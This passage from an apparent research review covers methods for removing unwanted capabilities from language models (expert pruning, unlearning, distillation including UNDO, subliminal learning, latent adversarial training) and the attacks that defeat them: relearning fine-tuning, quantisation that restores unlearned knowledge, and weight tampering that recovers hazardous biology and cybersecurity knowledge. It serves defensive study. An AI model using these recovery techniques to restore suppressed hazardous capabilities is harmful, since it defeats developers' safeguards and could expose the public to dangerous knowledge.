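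Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, found more specialisation in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. They ran the model on 25 problems from one subject, together with its own answers, and scored each expert in each layer:

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t} \rVert\,\left(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde{h}_t)\right)$$

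Here $g_{i,t}$ is the router's weight for expert $i$ on token $t$, and $e_{i,t}$ is the expert's output. An expert with a router weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5 contributes 1.5, more than one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1. The last factor compares the activations before the experts, $h_t$, with those after, $\tilde{h}_t$, so tokens that the experts barely change contribute little.

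Dong and colleagues kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer and deleted the other 128. They also tested each pruned model on other subjects.

| Test | Full model | Pruned for maths | Pruned for coding | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Coding | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
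| Medical exams | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
| Finance | 82.1 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Operating-system tasks | 40.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

The model pruned for coding kept 97% of its coding score, while its scores in mathematics and medicine fell by about half. Pruning therefore narrowed the model's behaviour without a forget set or any training. The narrowing was far from complete, because the model still solved 38% of the competition mathematics problems.

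Active scoping worked less well. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues removed only the experts that ranked in the top half for one subject and not for the other two. Removing these experts lowered the score in their subject from 77.1 to 67.3 for mathematics, from 63.3 to 55.7 for coding, and from 70.9 to 59.1 for science. Scores in the other subjects changed little. Most of the ability in each subject must therefore depend on experts shared with other subjects, or on parts of the network outside the experts.

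The choice of examples had a large effect. When Dong and colleagues scored the experts on ordinary web text, the pruned model got none of the competition mathematics or coding problems right. When they used pretraining text about mathematics, the model scored only 29.3 in mathematics, compared with 79.2 when they used worked problems. The company would therefore need examples of the model doing its job, because a collection of Python files might not preserve its ability to answer a customer's question about one.

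### How much of the loss is real

Deleting an expert leaves a gap whenever the router would have chosen it. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of filling the gap while deleting the same experts each time. One way substitutes the deleted expert's average output, and another sends the token to the next-best surviving expert.

Researchers removed half the experts from OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model, using school mathematics problems to decide which to keep. After replacing the removed experts with their average outputs, the model solved 21.6% of such problems. After rerouting inputs to the remaining experts instead, it solved 44.3%, nearly matching the full model's 45.5%. Both tests used the same surviving experts, with no training in between, so about half of the model's mathematical skill had only seemed to be lost with average outputs.

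Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how much capability pruning removes. A version of another model, Moonlight, with half its experts removed scored 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Ali and colleagues corrected for its preference for certain answer letters, the score rose to 37.7%.

Choosing experts for mathematics also did not make OLMoE especially narrow. On nine multiple-choice tests of other abilities, the full model averaged 66.8%, and guessing would give about 40.5%. The version pruned for mathematics scored 54.0% with rerouting, keeping about half of the full model's advantage over guessing. A version pruned on general text scored lower, at 51.5%. The two versions had 65% of their deleted experts in common, compared with 50% expected by chance.

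*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which a model pruned on mathematics problems scored 58.5% on MMLU, slightly above the unpruned model's 56.3%. Pruning for one subject can evidently remove mostly redundant material and leave the model's knowledge as broad as before.

Preserving the wanted skill is easier than removing unwanted ones. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), researchers removed half the experts from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. When they pruned it using mathematics data, it solved 89.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.1% before. When they pruned it using code, it solved 89.6% of coding problems, down from 93.3%. Studies like this aim to save memory, so keeping other skills is harmless or even welcome.

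The safety value of pruning depends on how quickly the lost skills return with training, and evidence on this is missing. Dong and colleagues did not retrain their pruned models, and Ali and colleagues leave open the effect of recovery fine-tuning. If the coding version of DeepSeek-R1 could regain its medical score from only 100 medical examples, pruning would have given little protection. This is plausible because the shared experts would still contain much of what the model needs for medicine.

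*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes separating hazardous knowledge from the rest of a model before deleting anything. Its method adds eight new experts to every layer of a finished model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and then removes them. The planned test is also closer to what narrowing needs, because it would measure hazardous knowledge during up to 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, with life-science material removed from the data. However, the method is a form of active scoping, and it depends on moving nearly all of the hazardous knowledge into the new experts before they are removed.

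### When rounding the weights restores knowledge

Developers often compress a model further by quantising it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that this can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. An attacker with the weights could recover the knowledge this way without any training data, and a developer could restore it by accident.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect by the way quantisation rounds each weight $w$ to one of a limited number of values. With $N$ bits per weight, it divides the range between the smallest weight, $w_{\min}$, and the largest into $2^N$ equal steps of size $\Delta$. It then replaces each weight with

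$$Q(w) = w_{\min} + k\Delta$$

where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $(w - w_{\min})/\Delta$.

Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1 and unlearning changes one of them from 0.30 to 0.31. With four bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is about 0.008 and the values round to 0.297 and 0.313, so the change remains.

For a weight at a random position between steps, a change of 0.01 has a 92% chance of disappearing when the weight is rounded to four bits. In the other 8% of cases, the weight moves by a whole step, more than 12 times the intended change. A small, carefully balanced edit therefore becomes a few large, scattered changes, which may no longer suppress the knowledge.

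One obvious remedy is to change the weights more during unlearning. The 2024 paper found that a higher learning rate showed promise against this kind of recovery but could damage the model's performance. It suggested changing only the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. A later method, *KUDA* (2026), resisted recovery better. Its researchers quantised their unlearned models to eight and four bits and found no consistent recovery of knowledge, although the four-bit models became somewhat less useful.

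Resistance to rounding is a weak test, since it doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning. Pruning passes it easily, because rounding cannot restore a neuron or expert that no longer exists. But if the company pruned its Python model, used light fine-tuning to suppress whatever remained, and then quantised the result, quantisation could undo the suppression. The company should therefore run its relearning tests on the compressed version it plans to release.

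## Whether distillation leaves unwanted capabilities behind

Pruning tries to remove unwanted skills from a network that already has them, whereas distillation can start with a student network that has random weights and teach it only the skills the developer wants. If the student learns Python by imitating a general model, the main risk is that it also learns virology from that model.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, whereas distillation trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

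$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Suppose that after some line of code the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

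and it falls to zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student therefore learns about plausible alternatives as well as the right answer. This makes distillation an efficient way to teach, but it also gives unwanted knowledge a way through.

### Same outputs, different starting weights

In the Korean experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues also trained a model that started with random weights to copy the English-only baseline, using the same mixture of English and Korean text as the bilingual model. Both students ended up producing almost the same outputs as the baseline.

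They repeated the test with arithmetic, using models with 300 million parameters. One model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, while the filtered-data baseline learned only addition and subtraction. Again, both the pretrained model and a randomly initialised one copied the baseline.

Lee and colleagues then attacked all the models by training them on the missing skill for 500 steps, using about eight million tokens of Korean or two million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. In both experiments and at all ten learning rates they tried, the student that started from pretrained weights regained the skill faster than the student that started from random weights. The latter relearned it about as slowly as the baseline.

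The students had the same teacher, the same text and nearly the same final outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The skill stayed in the weights even with a perfect target and nearly perfect imitation of it, which is a problem for unlearning methods that fine-tune a model to change its outputs.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already had a model trained on filtered data could deploy it and would have no need to distill it. Lee and colleagues therefore used the original model, after ordinary unlearning, as the teacher instead. They call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't matter that the teacher still has the skill somewhere in its weights.

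They made teachers with gradient difference and RMU, both described earlier, and with a third unlearning method, MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-set text, while a second loss term preserves its performance on the retain set. On the language task, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean contained almost no information.

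The student was the same size as the teacher and started with random weights. It trained on the teacher's predictions for the original pretraining data, including the Korean text, with no labels marking what to forget. Its predictions on Korean text therefore became as uninformative as the teacher's.

The distilled students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they had copied, in both experiments and with all three methods. Some came close to the filtered-data baseline. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where unlearning had worked poorly. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

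A teacher can also pass on a skill that it no longer shows. Suppose it answers 81 when asked for 12 × 7, but gives the correct answer, 84, a probability of 5% and all other answers much less. A student that matches those probabilities learns to rank 84 above every answer except 81. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they made a small story-writing model unlearn stories involving trees. Its student was vulnerable to relearning, which they would not have expected from a model trained on filtered stories. A developer should therefore check the teacher's full probabilities on unwanted material before distilling, since its most likely answers can look safe while the other probabilities pass on the skill.

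### Damaging a copy instead of starting afresh

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the teacher. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), first suppresses the skill, then damages every weight in a copy of the suppressed model, and finally distils the suppressed model into the damaged copy. If $\theta$ is a weight in the suppressed model, the damaged weight is

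$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a random number of the kind developers use to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Take a weight of 0.50 with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a random draw of 0.02:

$$\theta' = 0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.2 + 0.0012 = 0.2012$$

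Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight, which matches Lee and colleagues' results. When they varied both settings, $\alpha$ had a large effect on how well the model resisted relearning, $\beta$ usually had little, and shrinking without any noise could also work. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, none of the old weight remains and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and distilled each damaged model until it had either recovered at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skill or gone through the pretraining data once. More heavily damaged models resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, values below 0.55 helped little. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language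 model and 20% for the arithmetic model.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute figure is a little low because it counts only training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A training step takes roughly three times as much compute as running a model once, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third, which raises the range to 80% to 107%. The saving in labels is therefore more certain than the saving in compute.

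UNDO also did better than other methods designed to resist relearning. These included RepNoise; a method that seeks weights whose outputs change little under small disturbances; and UNDIAL, which distils without damaging the network. These methods often looked good straight after unlearning but deteriorated under attack. UNDIAL's weaker result suggests that distillation alone is not enough, which fits Lee's later argument in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that removal requires damaging the network.

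### A larger model and too little repair

The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge tested by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They first unlearned this knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO. The next table shows how well general knowledge, measured by MMLU, recovered from different amounts of damage.

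| Damage ($\alpha$, no added noise) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.60 | 25% |

The setting that had worked well on the small models reduced this model to guessing, so the main test used 0.25 instead. UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88 points. Given that loss, UNDO had no clear advantage over the rival methods.

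Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small language model did at $\alpha = 0.6$, repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. They also lacked Google's training data and used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and conversations generated by other models. The explanation is plausible, but it is untested until someone repairs a heavily damaged model of this size and attacks it.

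In this test, Lee and colleagues used an unusually varied set of attacks, including some that shrank the weights by 5% before retraining. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these than to other attacks, so anyone testing a narrowed model should include relearning attacks that first damage the weights slightly.

### How different is this from filtering?

In an online discussion of the work, one critic questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from filtering. As the critic understood RMU, it makes a model produce noise on text that looks harmful and leaves the model's behavior unchanged on everything else. Distilling such a model would amount to using a hidden classifier to decide which tokens to learn from. By this reasoning, a developer could instead label a little data, train an ordinary classifier on it, and skip the tokens it flags.

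The researchers answered that filtering requires a developer to predict which data will produce a capability. Unlearning starts from behaviour the model already shows, which helps when a harmful skill comes from a combination of harmless facts. They also noted that unlearning needs few labels. The critic replied that a classifier for filtering would need no more. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that filtering is impractical.

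The researchers' argument about behaviour has a similar weakness. A developer can adjust the unlearning until the model stops helping with bioweapons, but because unlearning is shallow, this does not show that its predictions on the relevant pretraining text have also become noise. The student learns from those predictions. The researchers suspect that small changes in a teacher's predictions on harmless text help to keep the skill out of the student, but they had not tested this. The critic was only about 60% confident of the opposing view.

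The critic also objected to the amount of compute UNDO required, having hoped for nearly full protection with 1% of the compute used in pretraining. UNDO needed about 30% to close half the gap between suppression and filtering. The researchers accepted that damaging selected weights might take less compute than damaging all of them. They also suggested that they had distilled inefficiently, and noted that AI companies often distil models anyway to make them cheaper to run. For such a company, unlearning first adds little compute. A partial run of UNDO could also show whether a full distillation is worthwhile, which the critic conceded was a good use for it.

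The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only relearning attacks, so other ways of bringing a skill back might work better.

### Methods that keep the original weights

Several papers from 2026 test ideas close to UNDO. In most of them the student keeps the original weights, so they also test whether a fresh or damaged network is necessary.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, shrink a fine-tuned model partway back towards its weights before fine-tuning, then briefly retrain it on the retain set. A two-number example shows why this might help. Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights by $(3, 2)$, where the retain set supports the 3 and only the forget set supports the 2. Shrinking by half gives $(1.5, 1)$, and retraining restores the first number to give $(3, 1)$. Together, the two steps lower the second number by 1. Doubling that change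 gives $(3, 0)$, the same result as training without the forget set.

This estimate is less accurate in real networks. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, it captured about 80% of the true change on the forgotten answers but also altered predictions about unrelated authors. Luong and Chen therefore use the shrunken model only to compute target predictions for the forget set, then distil these into the current model, and repeat the process several times. On TOFU, the results were on average 3.7 times closer to a retrained model than those of the next-best method. Luong and Chen also report that the model stays near the retrained one under relearning attacks.

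This seems to conflict with the finding that copying outputs leaves the skill behind, probably because TOFU tests facts added in fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted material. For virology learned throughout pretraining, the only such copy is a network with random weights.

*SHRED* (2026) distils a model's own edited predictions back into it. After a relearning attack, the model's score on the forgotten material rose by 0.15, compared with 0.47 for a model unlearned with NPO and 0.67 for one unlearned with RMU. The score of a model that had never seen the material rose by 0.05. Starting from the original weights therefore does not always lead to rapid relearning, although the SHRED model still recovered three times as much as the model that had never seen the material.

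In *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026), the teacher is the original model, prompted to behave as if it had unlearned, for example, the Harry Potter books. The student starts as the same model without the prompt and learns to match the teacher's highest-scoring tokens. Training needs only 100 or 200 questions and no examples of forbidden answers. Zhong and colleagues report that the unlearning withstands prompts designed to reverse it. But since the student starts with all the original knowledge, the oracle-matching experiment suggests that fine-tuning would bring much of it back.

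### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation may also transfer things that the training text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining responses sometimes says its favourite animal is the cat.

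If lists of numbers can pass on a fondness for cats, Python code might pass on something worse. The original explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In simplified form, let the student's weights be $\theta$ and the teacher's $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any text, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by $u = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Then

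$$u \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory covers only a single step and does not guarantee that the gradient alignment lasts through a longer training run.

This argument is more worrying for UNDO than for Unlearn-and-Distill, whose student starts from its own random weights, far from the teacher's. UNDO's student is a copy of the teacher with shrunken weights, and the teacher still stores the suppressed skill, so repairing the student's English might also restore some of its Korean. That may be one reason light damage gave only modest protection, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

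Random weights may not be a complete defence, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences can pass between models that differ in initial weights, training data, size and architecture. The student models in that paper learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as the students in UNDO do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, but cites evidence that it can cross between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects, as a general pretraining collection does.

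Noise may not block this transfer either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They did not distil an unlearned model into a damaged copy, as UNDO does, so their result does not show that UNDO's noise strengthens the transfer.

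Other findings are more reassuring. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but at rank 512 it was only 10.3%. Across their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, which is necessary for a student that starts from random weights. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the system prompt used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank training.

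A student also has much less to learn when it picks up a preference than when it picks up a skill. The student in the cat experiment already knows what cats are and only has to mention them more often, whereas a student that has never learned Korean would need its vocabulary and grammar. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, students with random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen it, so any Korean their teachers passed on subliminally was too little to speed up relearning much. The danger seems greater for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because a small change might be enough to produce them and a relearning test on facts would not detect it.

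### A student that sees only Python

All the successful tests of Unlearn-and-Distill used a forget set to prepare the teacher. Passive scoping has no forget set, so the company with the Python model would distil a teacher that still has its unwanted capabilities. To keep them out of the student, the company would rely on distilling only on in-distribution text.

Distillation can teach the student information that the training text doesn't state. In an example from the UNDO researchers, a developer wants a model not to know the location of one of a company's data centres. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions it but keeps a harmless sentence about another of the company's data centres. At the place name in that sentence, the teacher gives a high probability to both locations, so the student learns both. Similarly, a Python file containing a short list of viruses could teach the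 student the names of other viruses that the teacher rates as likely to come next.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers removed the forget data from the text used for distillation. With small story-writing models, the student still did well on the removed material, but the filtering worked with English and Korean. They suspect the results differed because the removed and remaining text were more similar in the stories than in the two languages. A teacher is unlikely to predict Korean words in English text, but a story without trees has many places where a tree could appear.

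Python would probably fall between these cases. Predicting ordinary code rarely involves predicting how to culture a virus, but scientific programs contain some biology, and files for sending email contain sample letters. The company could reduce the leak by removing such files from the distillation data, but to choose which ones to remove, it would have to list some of the dangers, which passive scoping is meant to avoid.

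The closest published test, *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used images. The researchers trained each teacher on one domain shared by all the teachers and one private to that teacher. In one dataset, the domains had the same 20 broad classes but different kinds of object within each class. A student that copied a teacher only on images from the shared domain learned only that domain. When the researchers added images from outside every teacher's training data, the student also learned some of the teacher's private domain without seeing any images from that domain.

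Michel and colleagues think a teacher's confident predictions transfer specific knowledge, while its uncertain ones reveal more general knowledge. For the company, this means the safest distillation data is text that clearly falls within the deployment's scope. Adding miscellaneous text to preserve the English needed for bug reports could also transfer skills the company did not mean to keep. The comparison with language models is loose, however, because recognising a new kind of object in a familiar class is closer to generalising than to learning a new subject. Michel and colleagues also wanted the transfer, so they had no reason to run relearning attacks.

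A student that sees only Python may also be worse at Python. Distillation gives it more information per token than ordinary training does, but the student still lacks the simpler skills that broad text teaches, and such skills mattered a lot in the parity experiment.

One participant in the online discussion proposed a way to make a specialist model without training it only on narrow data. A developer could take a leading model, apply UNDO to everything unrelated to accounting, and deploy the result as an accounting model that would struggle with chemistry questions. Lee's team expected such a model to be better than one trained only on the desirable data, but warned that the results would probably be complicated.

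For the Python model, the company could use MaxEnt to make a teacher's predictions uninformative on a broad sample of text about everything except Python and the skills it needs. It could then distil that teacher into a fresh student on a mixture of both kinds of text. The teacher's predictions would then give the student little information about most unwanted subjects, which distillation on Python alone cannot ensure. But the student could still learn about any subject missing from the sample. The company would also have to pay for nearly a full pretraining run, and repeat it for each deployment that needed a different set of skills.

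## Whether latent adversarial training removes capabilities or makes them harder to recover

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while an automated attack perturbs its activations, in the hope that a capability the attack cannot elicit has been removed. It takes far less compute than distilling a fresh student because it only fine-tunes the existing model.

### An attack inside the network

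Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model fail, then trains the model to handle them. The search can cover only a tiny fraction of what users might type, since there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that intermediate layers process abstract features, so a perturbation there can expose a weakness without the prompt that would normally trigger it.

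Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into a response. Let $y$ be the response the developer wants and $L$ the loss. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who chooses the perturbation $\delta_i$ that does the most damage without exceeding length $\epsilon$. The outer problem belongs to the developer, who adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low anyway. One training step goes as follows:

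1. The model processes a prompt up to the chosen layer.
2. The attack works out which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest and makes it. It repeats this several times, shrinking the total change back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it gets too long.
3. The model finishes processing the perturbed activations, and the developer's software measures the loss on the wanted response.
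4. The training algorithm changes the weights to reduce that loss.

Suppose a model has two activations, 1 and 0.25, and computes a score by multiplying them by 3 and 4 and adding the results. It refuses a virology question if the score is positive and answers it if the score is negative. The score is $3 + 1 = 4$, so it refuses. The worst attack of length 1 subtracts 0.6 from the first activation and 0.8 from the second, which lowers the score by 5 to −1, and the model answers. Training could fix this by doubling the activations to 2 and 0.5. The score would then be 8, or 3 under attack, so the model would refuse either way but retain all its virology knowledge.

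### What the attack aims for

The formula above describes untargeted LAT, in which the attack is optimized to make the model do badly at its intended task. For the Python model, that would mean causing bad code, and training would make its coding more robust. Because the loss function does not include virology, training would not reward the model for losing its virology knowledge, though it might lose some by accident, as in narrow fine-tuning.

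Targeted LAT gives the attack a particular bad response $\tilde{y}_i$ to aim for:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

If $\tilde{y}_i$ is a correct answer to a virology question, the attack pushes the model towards giving it, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. Deleting the knowledge would satisfy this objective, but so would making the answer require a perturbation slightly larger than $\epsilon$. This form of latent adversarial training is also active scoping, because someone has to supply the bad responses, and training does not reward forgetting anything they leave out.

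### The first unlearning results

Stephen Casper's team tested untargeted latent adversarial training in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on desirable examples alone, and measured how much worse it became at predicting undesirable text. This is close to passive scoping because the second stage used no undesirable text.

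On one dataset of harmless and harmful answers, LAT gave a better trade-off between forgetting the harmful text and keeping the harmless text than attacks on the word embeddings did. On another dataset, the model's losses on harmful and harmless text rose and fell together under every method, probably because the two kinds of text were very similar. The main experiments did not include a relearning attack, so they cannot distinguish erasure from suppression.

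*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* did test the targeted form this way. Abhay Sheshadri's team added LAT to two unlearning methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent, and tried to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP from Zephyr-7B. They then attacked the unlearned models by training them on the same two forget-set examples up to 20 times. On average, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning did not include LAT, and 59.9% when it did.

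The difference is smaller than it looks. The next table gives two of the comparisons. The original model scored 62.5% in biology and 43.2% in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25% in each.

| Method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| With LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
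| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| With LAT | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

The models with LAT regained as many points as the others, or more. They closed a smaller share of the gap because they started lower. LAT still leaves an attacker with a weaker model, but these two comparisons suggest that it deepened the suppression more than it slowed the recovery.

Adding LAT to RMU reduced general ability slightly, lowering scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions. Adding it to gradient ascent improved general scores.

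### A less favourable test in 2025

Che and colleagues gave LAT a harder test. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology, then attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, including perturbing activations, pruning and fine-tuning. For each method, they reported the version with the best balance of unlearning and general ability.

| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU |
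|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% |

Here RMU did slightly worse with LAT, as tampering closed 84% of the gap with it and 70% without it. This does not prove that LAT is harmful, because the two studies used different models and the version with LAT had unlearned less before tampering. Casper worked on both studies, so the second can hardly be a rival's unfair test. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning can easily undo leading unlearning methods.

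One method, which trains against simulated tampering, held the score to 36%. But the model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model often struggled to write fluent text, so the method did not usefully narrow the model's capabilities.

### Perturbing the weights

A relearning attack changes weights, so it makes sense to train against changes to weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalise. If $\ell_f$ is low when the model fails on the forget set and $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set, the objective is

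$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

The worst small change points straight up the slope of $\ell_f$, so the first term is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert$$

Training therefore favours weights around which the loss is flat. With $\rho = 0.01$, weights with a loss of 1.00 and a slope of 20 score 1.20, while weights with a loss of 1.05 and a slope of 2 score 1.07. Unlearning is slightly weaker with the second set, but a small change to the weights is less likely to undo it.

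Fan and colleagues combined SAM with NPO on Zephyr-7B and retrained the resulting model on a few forget-set examples. They also tried averaging the weights from several points in training, which, like SAM, flattens the loss.

| Method | WMDP biology | After 20 examples | After 60 examples | After 20 examples, three times | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
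| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

SAM lowers the MMLU score by two points, but NPO causes most of the drop, since Zephyr scored about 60% before unlearning in Sheshadri's experiments. The protection also fades quickly, as a single pass over sixty examples restored more than half of the lost score.

The size of the simulated attack may help explain this. With $\rho = 0.01$, it moves all seven billion weights a combined distance of only 0.01. One Adam step at a learning rate of 0.000001 changes each weight by about 0.000001, a combined distance of about 0.08. SAM chooses the most damaging direction, so its step does more damage than most steps of the same length, but real fine-tuning soon goes beyond the region that SAM flattened. Increasing $\rho$ is not an easy fix, because Fan and colleagues found that $\rho = 0.1$ interfered with the unlearning itself.

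*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retested SAM with a longer attack, training on 80% of the forget set for 100 passes and testing on the other 20%. After the attack, a Llama model unlearned with NPO and SAM scored 57.7% on cybersecurity, compared with 57.6% for the original model. SAM did much better when combined with stronger unlearning methods, so it may be a useful addition even if it is a poor defence alone. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, UNDO held up longer than SAM. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea behind SAM to models that handle images as well as text.

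### Several inhibitions instead of one

Deeb and Roger found that retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism, which they call an inhibitor, that suppresses all the facts. If so, retraining that removes the inhibitor for some facts would also remove it for the rest.

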